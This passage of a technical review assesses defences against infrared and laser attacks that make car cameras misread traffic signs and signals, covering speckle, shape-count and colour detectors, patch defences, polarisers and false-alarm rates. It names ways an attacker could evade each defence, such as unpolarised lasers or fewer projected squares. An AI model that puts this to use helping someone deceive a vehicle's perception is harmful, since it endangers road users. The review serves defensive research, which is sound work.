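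Often the camera can't see the patch of road where the lamp's reflection should appear. In a queue of traffic, other cars cover most of the road, and the detector ignores reflections from their paint. Snow or the crest of a hill can also hide the road. The detector could use another surface that it classifies as non-reflective, but the paper doesn't specify what happens if there is none. The detector would raise false alarms in traffic jams if it treated the lamp as infrared, and would miss attacks if it treated the lamp as harmless.

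An even simpler option for an adaptive attacker is to light the road as well as the camera. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Later work on the detector

Wang and colleagues consider a cutoff filter more robust than their program. They write that the filter works in different driving conditions and needs no complex machine learning, whereas the program is "highly sensitive to different light conditions, object materials and weather conditions" and needs a large amount of training data. They proposed the program anyway because the filter adds cost and affects night vision, while software needs no change to the camera.

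No published study appears to have reproduced the detector or improved on it. Sato and colleagues describe the detector and repeat, without testing, the claim that infrared light does not reflect off roads. They note that it can't detect their own attack, because a sign is not a light source and isn't expected to cast a glow on the road. Zimmer and colleagues compare several defences against infrared patterns but leave this one out. Kühr and colleagues cite the 2021 attack, but their detector uses the colour of the infrared light in the picture instead of its reflection.

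Software can detect lamps more directly, without relying on the road, by comparing pictures from two cameras on the car, one with a cutoff filter and one without. A real red signal appears in both pictures, while an infrared lamp is bright only in the unfiltered one. This would work on wet and dry roads and in heavy traffic, as long as both cameras could see the lamp, but it requires a filter, which the 2021 detector was meant to avoid.

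## Software that finds infrared patterns on traffic signs

The 2021 reflection test can't protect traffic signs, which give off no light of their own. Sato et al., Zimmer et al. and Kühr et al. each used infrared light to make an unfiltered camera misread a sign, and each wrote a program to detect their own attack. One program looks for the grain of laser light, one for an unusual number of shapes, and one for a colour imbalance around overexposed areas. A camera with an infrared cutoff filter wouldn't need these programs.

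### The grain of laser light

Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. People saw nothing unusual, but the camera recorded a coloured spot, which covered 7 to 17 percent of the sign in the outdoor tests. The laser didn't have to track the car, because the sign stays still. When the researchers drove towards the sign at 5 to 13 km/h, their classifiers misread it in at least 80 percent of frames, by day and by night.

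The waves in laser light stay in step, unlike those from a lamp. A traffic sign looks smooth, but its surface is rough compared with the wavelength of light, so the waves that reach any one pixel have travelled slightly different distances. At some pixels they reinforce each other and at others they cancel. This gives the spot a random grain of bright and dark dots, called speckle. On the camera's chip, the grains are about

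1.2 × wavelength × f-number

across, where the f-number is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. For 780 nm light and a lens at f/2, that is about 1.9 micrometres. Pixels in car cameras are typically 2 to 3 micrometres wide, so the brightness can jump from one pixel to the next. The distance to the sign hardly matters, so the grain stays equally fine as the car approaches, while dirt or print on the sign grows larger in the picture.

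The detector works on the part of the picture that the recognition software has marked as a sign. A colour mask keeps only the pixels whose colour infrared light could produce on this camera. For the OnSemi sensor in the tests, these colours ranged from light to dark orange in bright surroundings and from pale violet to pinkish purple in dim ones.

The program then analyses spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across the picture. A Gaussian filter blurs the picture by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. Blurring keeps gradual changes and removes abrupt ones, so comparing the original with the blurred version reveals where brightness changes abruptly. Speckle has many more of these abrupt changes than an evenly painted surface. The edges of letters have them too, but the mask should exclude most of those edges because of their colour.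 The program reports an attack if more than 1 percent of the selected region has abrupt changes. Sato and colleagues chose 1 percent because ordinary signs contain little fine detail.

They tested the program on 75 ordinary and 75 attacked images by day, and the same numbers at night. By day it detected 96 percent of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.7 percent. At night it detected 92 percent, with 6.7 percent false positives. (The paper's introduction pairs the 96 percent with the 6.7 percent, but these come from different conditions.)

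The false positive rates correspond to two images by day and five at night. With so few images, the true rate at night could be from about 2 to 15 percent, and the difference between day and night may be due to chance. The test also favours the detector, because the researchers measured the colour ranges with the same camera, in the same outdoor experiments that supplied the images. They used only stop and speed limit signs. American roadwork signs are orange, so they might pass the daytime colour mask, and any fine texture on them could then cause a false alarm.

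A stronger laser could also defeat the detector. Sato and colleagues showed that the attack still works when more than half of the pixels in the spot are saturated. Saturated pixels are all white, so they show no grain and no orange or purple color. The paper doesn't report how the detector handles such spots. It is also unclear whether the detector works at higher speeds, because a camera that moves during the exposure blurs the speckle, and the tests stopped at 13 km/h.

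### Counting the shapes on a sign

Zimmer and colleagues shone an infrared lamp through a printed film to cast a pattern of small squares on the sign. People can't see the pattern, but the camera records a sign broken up into blocks. The pattern can be complex enough to make the classifier report a particular wrong sign, such as a limit of 30 km/h instead of 100. From a car driving at 10 or 30 km/h, the attack worked in 80 to 99 percent of frames, depending on the intended error.

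The speckle test doesn't work on this attack. A lamp of this type, like an LED, emits a range of wavelengths from many independent points, and each combination of wavelength and point would produce its own speckle pattern. These patterns overlap and even out. With N independent patterns of equal strength, the contrast falls to 1/√N of its original value, so 10,000 patterns leave 1 percent. Zimmer and colleagues could not run the speckle detector because its code was not available to them, but the physics is well established. The test doesn't work on the spinning display for the same reason, and also because the display's LEDs shine straight at the camera instead of reflecting off a rough surface.

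Their own detector uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model from Meta that outlines each shape it finds in a picture. An ordinary speed limit sign has few shapes: a red ring, a white disc, the digits and the holes in the digits. The squares add many more. The program counts the shapes and reports an attack if the count exceeds a threshold.

For images from a stationary camera, the researchers used 54 ordinary and 400 attacked images and set the threshold at 22 shapes. No ordinary image raised an alarm, and 2.05 percent of the attacked ones got through. They summarise this as an F1 score of 99 percent, where

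F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed attacks).

In the test from a moving car, which used 476 ordinary and 1,158 attacked images, the best threshold was only 9. At that threshold, the detector missed 25.3 percent of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of the ordinary ones (about 16), for an F1 score of 85 percent. The paper attributes the decline to images taken from up to 30 metres away, in which the sign is small and hard to divide into shapes. The F1 score also depends on the share of attacked images, which was more than two thirds in this test but would be almost zero on a real road.

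The difference between the two thresholds is a practical problem because a car's distance from a sign changes as it approaches. A threshold of 22 would miss many attacks at a distance, and a threshold of 9 might flag ordinary signs up close. A threshold that rises with the size of the sign in the picture would probably work better, but the paper doesn't test one. The researchers also chose each threshold using the same images they used to report its performance, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new images.

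Graffiti, stickers, the shadows of leaves and lines of small text add shapes to harmless signs. An attacker could also use fewer squares to avoid detection. In a set of real infrared photographs, 16 or fewer simulated squares made the classifier misread every sign. Such a pattern might stay below the threshold of 22, though perhaps not below 9. Computing time could be another obstacle. The version of Segment Anything in these tests has about 300 million parameters, roughly twelve times as many as the ResNet-50 classifier, and the paper gives no processing time.

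### Colours around overexposed areas

The spinning display adds one bright disc or a few sectors, so counting shapes would probably not reveal it. Kühr and colleagues instead detect it by the colour at its edges. Their Sony IMX708 sensor records the 860 nm light as magenta, a mix of red and blue, because its green filters let less of the light through. In the middle of the display, all three colours are at their maximum and the picture is white. Towards the edge, the light is weaker and green drops below its maximum before red and blue do.

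The program first finds pixels whose red, green and blue values are all close to 255, the maximum. It joins neighbouring pixels of this kind into regions and discards the small ones. It then draws a slightly larger rectangle around each remaining region and counts the pixels inside it that have a red value in the top five levels. It does the same for green and blue. It reports an infrared display if the red and blue counts are both higher than the green count.

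Kühr and colleagues ran the program on more than 180,000 images:

| Test | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Stop sign, 30 cm display | 79% |
| Stop sign, 30 cm display, at night | 99% |
| 30 km/h sign, 30 cm display | 78% |
| 30 km/h sign, 30 cm display, at night | 89% |
| 30 km/h sign, 20 cm display | 55% |
| 30 km/h sign, 10 cm display | 66% |
| Portable 15 cm display | 98% |
| 30 cm display in a less effective position | 69% |

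Detection was better at night, when the camera uses longer exposures and the display saturates more pixels. The 20-centimetre display was harder to detect than the 10-centimetre one, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

Only two of about 27,000 ordinary images raised a false alarm, a rate of 0.007 percent and by far the lowest of the three detectors. However, the images are frames from 30-second videos, all showing one of two signs. At 30 frames a second, they would come from only about 30 videos, which is much weaker evidence than 27,000 separate scenes. The rate on the road could be many times higher. Real traffic has many bright objects that these videos probably lack, such as pink and purple shop signs. Ordinary lenses also tend to produce purple fringes around very bright objects, because they don't focus all colours at exactly the same point. Such a fringe beside a headlight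 or a reflection of the sun could produce the same imbalance.

### Dependence on one sensor's colours

Both the speckle detector and the colour count depend on the false colour that infrared light produces, which varies with the sensor's colour filters, the camera's colour balancing and the surroundings. The four cameras that Sato and colleagues tested recorded the laser spot in different colours. On the OnSemi sensor in a dim room, blue values rose by at least 30 levels more than red or green once the laser was strong enough, while outdoors in daylight the spot was orange.

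A rule that works on one sensor at night can fail on another by day. The rule for the spinning display requires red and blue to both exceed green. The violet and purple that Sato and colleagues measured in dim light meet it, with red values of 207 to 218, green of 112 to 159 and blue of 214 to 255. The daytime orange has red values of 204 to 255, green of 102 to 178 and blue of 0 to 102, so the rule would miss it because blue is the lowest. This comparison may be inexact, since direct LED light might look different from a reflected laser spot.

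The colour of infrared light in a camera image also depends on its wavelength. Zimmer and colleagues took most of their pictures with the same IMX708 sensor and found that their 808 nm lamp mainly raised the red values. At longer wavelengths, the three colour filters pass more similar amounts of light, so a source around 940 nm would look closer to white and leave less colour imbalance to detect.

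A manufacturer would therefore have to measure the false colours for each camera model, over a range of wavelengths and lighting conditions, and repeat this after changing the sensor or the colour processing. RCCB cameras, which have no green pixels, would need a new rule. Counting shapes should depend less on the camera's colours, as long as the squares contrast with the rest of the sign.

### Why general defences did poorly

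A single defence against every kind of altered image would be more convenient. *PatchCleanser* (2021), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, describes a leading candidate that works with any image classifier. The defence assumes that the attacker controls one patch of limited size, such as a sticker, and covers parts of the picture with masks. The masks overlap so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

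The classifier reads the picture once under each mask. If all the readings agree, the program accepts the result. If some differ from the majority, the program adds every second mask, one at a time, to the masked pictures that produced them. If a differing reading stays the same under all the second masks, the program accepts it, because the first mask probably hid the patch. Otherwise, the program accepts the majority reading.

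If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, this procedure mathematically guarantees that no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations, including each mask on its own, and a single wrong label removes the guarantee.

Traffic signs often fail this condition, because 30 and 80 look the same when a mask covers the digits. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the effect on German signs. A small, normally trained network misclassified about 3 percent of signs when a single mask was at the border of the picture, and 50 to 59 percent when it was over the centre. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test qualified for the guarantee. Across all signs, 1.7 percent qualified with this network and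 4.8 percent with ResNet-50.

Sato and colleagues found that PatchCleanser made classifiers less accurate on both ordinary signs and signs under a simulated version of their laser attack. On ordinary signs, it reduced average accuracy from 95 to 82 percent when set for small patches, and to 66 percent when set for larger ones. On attacked signs, accuracy fell from 29 to 4 percent with either setting. One classifier identified every attacked stop sign correctly without PatchCleanser and none with it. In one example, the classifier labelled a stop sign as a yield sign under every combination of masks, so PatchCleanser accepted the wrong answer. The theorem still holds, but it only covers pictures that the classifier identifies correctly under all the masks, and few pictures of traffic signs meet that condition.

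Saxena and colleagues improved this by training the classifier on masked signs, with one of the masks chosen from the central part of the picture half the time. The share of signs with a guarantee rose to 60 percent for ResNet-50, and accuracy against digital patches rose from 75 to 86 percent. This helps against small stickers but doesn't solve the infrared problem. Their patches cover 2.4 percent of the picture, while the laser spot covers up to 17 percent of the sign and the projected pattern covers all of it, so a mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the sign.

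Smoothing the image did somewhat better. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated specks but leaves blocks wider than about half the filter. Zimmer and colleagues tested two kinds of smoothing on simulated infrared patterns in near darkness, where the attack is strongest. The attack's success rate fell from 95 percent to 62 percent with one and 68 percent with the other. Adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from attacked images with the correct labels, lowered it to 63 percent.

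Tests in visible light provide similar evidence. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared nine general defences against shadows, stray light and stickers, using four networks and two sets of signs. Each defence reduced accuracy in at least one combination. For German signs, a median filter lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on unaltered images and by 6 to 13 points on shadowed ones, probably because it blurs details that the classifier needs. The paper's own method, which trains the classifier with written descriptions of each sign, improved accuracy against every attack tested, by up to 13 points. The tests didn't include infrared light, and the paper's best network still misread about a quarter of the shadowed German signs.

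Zimmer and colleagues argue that their attack is too steady to be caught by checks for consistency over time, which rely on the chance that a false sign may flicker as the car approaches. In their best case, a video of 163 frames, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer in all but one frame. For some of the other intended errors, the attack failed in 15 to 20 percent of frames, which a consistency check might detect. The researchers didn't run any of the published checks, partly because they could not get the code for some of them, so their conclusion about these checks is less certain than the others.

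### False alarms when attacks are rare

The detectors built for infrared light perform much better than the general defences, but their false positive rates are a serious problem because almost every sign is harmless. Suppose that one sign in 100,000 is under attack, which is probably far too many, and that a car checks one image of each sign. With the speckle detector's night-time results, 100,000 signs would give

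- 1 × 92% = 0.92 true alarms
- 99,999 × 6.7% ≈ 6,700 false alarms

or about 7,300 false alarms for each true one. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore about 0.014 percent. A car that passes 100 signs an hour would raise six or seven false alarms in that hour, and would on average drive for more than 1,000 hours before it met a real attack.

The same calculation for all three detectors gives:

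| Detector and test | Attacks detected | False positives | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle, day | 96% | 2.7% | about 2,800 |
| Speckle, night | 92% | 6.7% | about 7,300 |
| Shape count, stationary camera | 98% | 0 of 54 images | unknown |
| Shape count, moving car | 75% | 3.4% | about 4,500 |
| Colour count | 55–99% | 0.007% | about 7 to 13 |

The shape count raised no false alarms in the 54 images of the stationary test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in daily driving. Only the colour count has a plausible false-alarm rate, and that rate comes from few scenes. If attacks are a hundred times rarer than assumed here, every figure in the last column is a hundred times higher.

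Running all three detectors together would catch more attacks, because each looks for a feature that is mostly absent from the attacks the other two detect. But it would also combine their false alarms. Roughly one ordinary sign in ten would raise an alarm at the rates measured for the shape count from a moving car and for the speckle test at night.

### Combining several frames

A car's camera captures each sign in many frames, so the car could respond only if the speckle detector flags at least four of five. If errors were independent between frames, this would cut the false positive rate from 6.7 percent to about 0.01 percent and raise the true positive rate from 92 to about 95 percent. There would be about 10 false alarms for each true one instead of 7,300. The delay is acceptable, because five frames at 30 frames a second take a sixth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3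 metres.

Errors in successive frames are not independent, though. A sign that raises a false alarm because of its colour or texture will probably do so again in the next frame, so combining frames removes only the random errors. If just one in ten false alarms has a lasting cause like this, 0.67 percent of ordinary signs will trigger the detector every time, and there will still be about 700 false alarms for each true one. None of the three papers reports how often the same harmless sign is flagged repeatedly, which a manufacturer would need to know.

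Missed attacks also tend to be consecutive. The shape count works poorly on distant signs, so it might miss an attack in all the early frames and detect it only when the car is close. This matters because some cars store the early reading. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent production models from leading brands. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

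Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to add a false one. To hide a sign, the attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has five independent chances to detect it and the attack works 80 percent of the time, the sign stays hidden in 0.8⁵ = 33 percent of approaches. To make the car store a false sign, the attack has to work only once in those five chances, so a 10 percent success rate each time would be enough to add one in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent of approaches.

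An attack that makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign both hides the real sign and creates a false one. If the car has read the stop sign correctly once, it may remember the sign. But if a detector misses a quarter of the attacked frames, the car may store a false speed limit from one of them. An alarm should therefore reject the current frame and also cancel or mark any earlier reading of the same sign.

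In the same study, printed stickers that had hidden signs from research models worked on production cars in only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Sato, Zimmer, Kühr and their colleagues tested their infrared attacks only on research models, so all the attack success rates above may be much lower on production cars. The rates could also be higher for particular cars, since the two sticker combinations that worked did so in every trial.

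### What a car should do after an alarm

An alarm warns the car not to trust a reading, but doesn't identify the sign. The three papers don't specify what the car should do next. Ignoring the sign is the simplest response, but it makes the attack easier. An attacker who can't make the classifier misread a stop sign could still trigger the detector, causing the car to discard the correct reading.

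Braking hard is no better. Nearly all alarms would be false, so the vehicle's response has to be mild enough to be harmless when there is no attack.

For a speed limit, the car could keep to the lowest of the limits it has good reason to consider valid, such as the previous limit and the one on its map, and slow down gradually if necessary. An implausibly low reading, such as 20 km/h on a motorway, shouldn't count by itself. Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps of new roads and construction zones are often missing or out of date, and expect that a car that reads 20 km/h where its map shows 80 will probably brake. After an alarm, the car should usually give the map more weight than the suspicious sign.

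A possible stop sign is different, because slowing down and preparing to stop at a junction delays the car by a few seconds, while missing the sign could cause a crash. The car could use evidence that a pattern on the sign doesn't affect, such as the layout of the junction, stop lines on the road, and crossing traffic detected by LiDAR. A second camera with an infrared cutoff filter would be even better, because it could read the sign itself. In a car with an attentive driver, the software could also show that it is uncertain about the sign, provided false alarms were rare.

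Fleet operators could also have cars report the location of each flagged sign, so that a person could check the images once and mark harmless signs as safe. Most recurring false alarms would then stop after the first few cars had passed, and an alarm at a sign that had never caused one before would be much more informative. The reviewer would need the original camera images, because a person standing in front of the sign would see nothing wrong.

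## Removing visible laser beams with a polariser or with software

An infrared cutoff filter lets visible laser light through to the camera. Duan and colleagues (2021) showed that a laser beam crossing the view of a traffic sign can make a classifier misidentify the sign. A filter could block a narrow band of colour, but the attacker could switch to a laser of another wavelength. In *Laser Shield*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) use polarisation instead of colour to separate the laser from the scene. They put a polariser in front of the lens and turn it until the beam is faintest.

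### How a polariser weakens a laser beam

Light is a wave that oscillates at right angles to its direction of travel. In light from the sun or a lamp, the direction of oscillation changes constantly and at random, so the light is unpolarised. Many lasers emit linearly polarised light, which oscillates in one fixed direction. A polariser passes only the part of the wave that oscillates along its transmission axis. According to Malus's law, the brightness of polarised light after the polariser is

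I = I₀ cos²θ,

where I₀ is its brightness before the polariser and θ is the angle between its oscillation and the axis. At 90 degrees, an ideal polariser blocks the light completely.

In unpolarised light every value of θ is equally common, so the average of cos²θ is one half. *PARAPH* (2016), a paper on using polarisation to tell real faces from fake ones, gives the same result. Turning the polariser therefore changes the laser's brightness but leaves an unpolarised scene at half its normal brightness.

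The polariser in the tests had an extinction ratio of 100:1, so it passes 1 percent as much polarised light at the darkest angle as at the brightest. Adding that leakage to Malus's law gives these values:

| Degrees away from the darkest angle | Laser light passed | Laser brightness relative to the scene, compared with no polariser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% |
| 20 | 13% | 25% |
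| 30 | 26% | 52% |
| 45 | 51% | 101% |
| 90 | 100% | 200% |

The last column is more useful because a camera makes up for the lost light with a longer exposure or more gain, which also brightens the laser. A 10-degree error does little harm. At 45 degrees the polariser has no benefit, and beyond that it makes the beam stand out more than it would without a polariser.

The polariser's angle must be more accurate for stronger beams. If a beam is 20 times as bright as the camera can represent, 13 percent of its light still saturates the pixels, and the beam looks almost the same in the image. At 10 degrees from the darkest angle, the same beam falls to about 80 percent of the maximum the camera can represent.

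### Searching for the darkest angle

The camera doesn't know how the laser is polarised, so Laser Shield has to search. At each angle it computes what the paper calls the RGB energy of the picture,

E = Σ (R² + G² + B²),

where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of a pixel and the sum covers all pixels. Squaring gives bright pixels, such as those in the beam, more weight than dim ones.

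Image processing more often uses the energy of a greyscale picture, which combines the colours as 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B before squaring. These weights are based on human sight and give blue little influence. A pixel with a blue value of 200 and no red or green adds 40,000 to the RGB energy, but only about 520 to the greyscale energy. The researchers compared both measures, and two others based on plain brightness, with the curve that Malus's law predicts. RGB energy had the smallest error in both scenes they show. In one, its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.291 for greyscale energy.

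The search itself is simple:

1. Start at any angle and compute the RGB energy.
2. Turn the polariser by a fixed step and compute it again.
3. Continue until the polariser has turned 90 degrees.
4. Return to the angle with the lowest energy.

The paper states in the third step that a 90-degree sweep covers the full range of brightness, but this is true only if the sweep starts at the brightest or darkest angle. The darkest angle recurs every 180 degrees, so a 90-degree sweep from a random start includes it only half the time. In the worst case, the sweep ends 45 degrees short of it and the polariser does nothing useful. A 180-degree sweep would solve this but take twice as long. The laboratory pictures probably didn't reveal the problem, because in the published examples the beam fades out completely within the 90 degrees tested.

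### What the laboratory test measured

The researchers photographed three signs (a blue U-turn sign, a red no-passing sign and a yellow crosswalk sign) in a dark optics laboratory. They crossed each sign with a red, a green or a blue beam from a 200-milliwatt laser pointer, in three directions. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 scenes. They took one picture of each scene without the polariser and ten with it, at angles from 0 to 90 degrees, and added one picture of each sign without a laser:

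27 × 11 + 3 = 300 images.

Laser Shield corrected 100 percent of the scenes in which the laser had misled the classifier and preserved 100 percent of the readings that were already correct. The paper compares it with three kinds of image processing. The first reduces the number of colour levels. The second, called pixel deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones. The third uses a diffusion model, an image-generating network, to paint over the beam.

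| Method | Attacked scenes corrected | Correct readings preserved | Reported time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colour levels | 33% | 89% | 0.66 ms |
| Pixel deflection | 44% | 89% | 8.1 ms |
| Diffusion model | 89% | 83% | 3.5 s |
| Laser Shield | 100% | 100% | 0.35 ms |

These percentages come from only 27 scenes. According to the paper's text, the laser misled the classifier in roughly half of them, but the only split that fits the table is 9 misled and 18 unaffected. On that split, the diffusion model corrected 8 of the 9 misled scenes and Laser Shield corrected all 9. If the polariser's true success rate were only 72 percent, it would still correct nine out of nine about 5 percent of the time. If 14 scenes were misled, as the text implies, the same would be true of a success rate of 81 percent and 14 corrections out of 14. Finding no harm in 18 scenes is compatible with a true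 rate of harm of up to about 15 percent. All the scenes also share a laboratory and a set of laser pointers, so they are less varied than 27 places on a road.

The classifier's task was easy. The classifier was a ResNet-50 network that recognises everyday objects, and any sign counted as correctly classified if the output was "street sign". The network didn't have to distinguish a U-turn sign from a no-passing sign, as a car must. A faint remnant of the beam across a digit or an arrow might have more effect on a classifier that has to identify the specific sign.

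The results at the ten angles are better evidence that polarisation was responsible. Across the misled scenes, the classifier was right at 60 percent of the angles, including seven of ten for one crosswalk scene and four of ten for one no-passing scene. The polariser dims the scene by the same amount at every angle, so if dimming alone had corrected the readings, the classifier should have been right at the other 40 percent too. A polariser fixed at a random angle would be cheaper because it needs no motor, and it would have corrected about six in ten of these attacks.

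A simulation with 500 digital images gave similar results. The researchers added a solid band of colour to each image, then removed part of it. Removing 40 percent of the band's brightness corrected 54 percent of the images, and removing 80 percent corrected 87 percent. Removing all of it corrected every image, because that restores the original. The polariser removes about 87 percent of the laser light when it is misaligned by 20 degrees, so it should still correct roughly nine images in ten.

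Tests outside the laboratory covered only three scenes. Under attack, the classifier labelled a red stop sign an analog clock, a blue bicycle-lane sign a balloon and a white car a spotlight. With the polariser, it recognised both signs as street signs and the car as a minivan.

### Unpolarised lasers and polarised daylight

Laser Shield depends on the laser being polarised and the light from the scene being unpolarised. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general difference between lasers and natural light, but some lasers are unpolarised and some natural light is polarised.

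Some lasers emit unpolarised light, and an ordinary optical fibre can scramble the polarisation of others. Light can also be circularly polarised, meaning its direction of oscillation rotates continuously, and a linear polariser passes half of such light whatever the polariser's angle. In all these cases the polariser dims the laser and the scene equally, so an adaptive attacker could defeat it by changing the light source, without more power. *Fooling Polarization-based Vision using Locally Controllable Polarizing Projection* (2023) describes an adapted commercial LCD projector that controls the polarisation of its light from point to point. The paper used it against programs that recognise glass or estimate the shape of objects from polarisation, and people could rarely tell its light from ordinary light.

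A polarised laser can lose its polarisation on the way to the camera. A beam passing in front of a sign is visible from the side only because air and dust scatter some of its light. Air molecules largely preserve the polarisation, but fog and irregular dust partly scramble it, as does a matt painted sign if the laser makes a spot on it. If a share P of the light remains polarised, a polariser at the best angle passes (1 − P)/2 of it. The polariser also halves the brightness of the scene, so the beam's brightness relative to the scene falls to 1 − P of its original value. That is a fifth for a beam that is still 80 percent polarised, but a half for one that is 50 percent polarised. The paper doesn't report how polarised the light reaching its camera was.

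Traffic signals are probably a harder case. Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, shone lasers into an older signal with an incandescent bulb in front of a mirror. The mirror scattered the laser light, so the lamp appeared lit. With visible lasers, one of three recognition programs read red as green, and all three read green as some form of red. The light passes through the coloured lens twice and bounces around the housing, which may scramble much of its polarisation. No one appears to have tested a polariser on this attack. An infrared cutoff filter would stop the infrared version, which made a program read red as green in 86 percent of frames in an indoor test at walking pace.

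Bhupathiraju and colleagues suggest checking whether two lamps are lit at once. This works well for red and green, which a working signal shouldn't show together. It doesn't help when a power cut has turned the signal off, and red with yellow is a normal phase in some countries.

Daylight and reflections can make the search choose the wrong angle. Blue sky is partly polarised, and so is light reflected from glass or a wet road. Suppose the sky fills 30 percent of the picture with average colour values of 150, and turning the polariser changes them by 30 percent either way. The energy then changes by 24,300 per pixel, averaged over the whole picture. A saturated red beam covering 2 percent of the picture changes it by at most 1,300. The search would therefore find the angle that darkens the sky, whatever the polarisation of the laser.

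The attack works mainly at night, when the sky is dark but a wet road still reflects headlights and street lamps. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, light reflected from smooth water 8.5 metres ahead is about 30 percent polarised. Computing the energy only around each detected sign would reduce the effect of these reflections, if the software could still find the sign behind the beam.

Several beams at once are harder for a polariser to block. If two equally bright beams have polarisations 30 degrees apart, the best compromise is to set the polariser 15 degrees from the blocking angle of each, which lets through about 8 percent of both. If their polarisations are at right angles, the polariser passes the same total brightness at every angle, and blocking one beam completely means passing all of the other. The laboratory scenes each had a single laser colour, so they don't test this.

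### Turning the polariser on a moving car

The reported 0.35 milliseconds covers only the calculation of RGB energy, not turning the polariser or taking the pictures. The search needs a new picture at every angle. At 30 frames a second, ten pictures take a third of a second, nearly 1,000 times the reported figure, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in that time. A full 180-degree sweep in 10-degree steps takes 18 pictures, or 0.6 seconds and 8.3 metres. The motor also has to start, stop and settle between pictures, which could easily take longer than the exposures.

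The method also compares the energy of successive pictures, which works only if nothing but the polariser changes between them. On a road, the scene changes too. The headlights of an oncoming car could raise the energy mid-sweep and lead the search to the wrong angle. The paper also doesn't specify when a search should begin. A camera that searches all the time takes many of its pictures at unhelpful angles, while one that waits for an attack needs a detector to start the search.

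The polariser halves the light reaching the camera on every journey, though the vast majority involve no attack. The camera can double its exposure time, which doubles motion blur, or use a noisier signal. The paper reports that the polariser doesn't make signs less visible, but its pictures show stationary signs, which reflect light well. The loss of visibility would be greater for a dark object lit by the car's own headlights. Their light weakens roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian who is just bright enough at 60 metres without the polariser would have to be at about 42 metres with it. This rough estimate ignores the shape of the headlight beam, but it is a large loss of range for a defence against a rare attack.

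Zhang and colleagues write that they were unable to install the system on a self-driving vehicle, and they leave this to future work. No later test on a vehicle appears to exist. Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Lijun Chi* (2025) announces a thesis by one of the researchers that includes Laser Shield, but does not mention installing it on a vehicle.

A sensor with built-in polarisers would avoid the motor. *PARAPH* describes a camera with a grid of pixel-sized polarisers, and such sensors now exist as single chips, in colour as well as monochrome. A typical one has polarisers at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees over each group of four pixels. If these pixels measure A, B, C and D, the brightness of the unpolarised light is

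A + C − √((A − C)² + (B − D)²).

Suppose the scene supplies 100 units of unpolarised light and a laser adds 80 units polarised at 45 degrees. The four readings are 90, 130, 90 and 50, and the formula gives 180 − 80 = 100, the correct value for the scene. The calculation needs only one frame and handles each part of the image separately, so it could remove two beams with different polarisations if they don't overlap. However, it fails when pixels saturate, and the sensor loses some resolution and still receives only half the scene's light at each pixel. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a sensor, but it looks like a more practical way to use their idea in a car.

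### Software that recognises beams and spots

Software does not reduce the light that reaches the camera. *Laser Guard* (Chi and Msahli, 2025), which shares an author with Laser Shield, describes a program that detects both laser beams and laser spots. Hu, Wang and colleagues describe the laser spot attack in *Adversarial Laser Spot*. Chi and Msahli assembled several thousand attacked images and found that the laser usually covers a large area, contrasts strongly with its surroundings and varies little in brightness. Their program first estimates which part of the image the laser has altered, then uses statistics of that part to decide whether it is abnormal. The speckle test for infrared lasers looks for fine grain instead.

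The program detected about 70 to 75 percent of the attacked images of street signs and 80 percent of those of other objects. It took about 24 milliseconds on average for spots and 57 for beams. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.8 metres in 57 milliseconds, so the delay is acceptable. But at 57 milliseconds per image, the program could check only about every second frame at 30 frames a second.

These results cover only attacked images and include no false positive rate, so they don't show whether the program is usable on a road. It could mistake brake lights, neon signs and LED strips for laser beams, because they are also bright, evenly coloured areas with sharp edges.

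In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied lasers with fixed settings. Earlier attacks adjusted the laser for each scene, which is hard to do in real time. Fixed bright streaks and neon-green circles also made the software recognise objects less accurately, and they interfered with the combination of camera and LiDAR data. Simple image filters and colour checks detected the obvious patterns, but subtler ones required geometric analysis, so the final detector uses both statistical and geometric features.

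It reached more than 90 percent accuracy on a compact computer. This is not necessarily better than Laser Guard's 70 to 75 percent, because accuracy includes results on harmless images as well as attacked ones, and the two programs were tested on different images. If half the test images were harmless and the errors were evenly split, 90 percent accuracy would mean a false positive rate of 10 percent, or three false alarms a second at 30 frames a second. A program can also learn a fixed pattern more easily than one that an attacker changes in response to the defence.

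Software could restore the picture without a polariser by painting over the beam. The diffusion model in the Laser Shield test did this fairly well, but it took 3.5 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h would travel 49 metres. Faster computers will reduce the delay, but a more serious problem is that the model generates a plausible replacement for whatever the beam hid. A restored sign could be correctly classified as a "street sign" and still show the wrong speed limit.

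### Lasers timed to the rolling shutter

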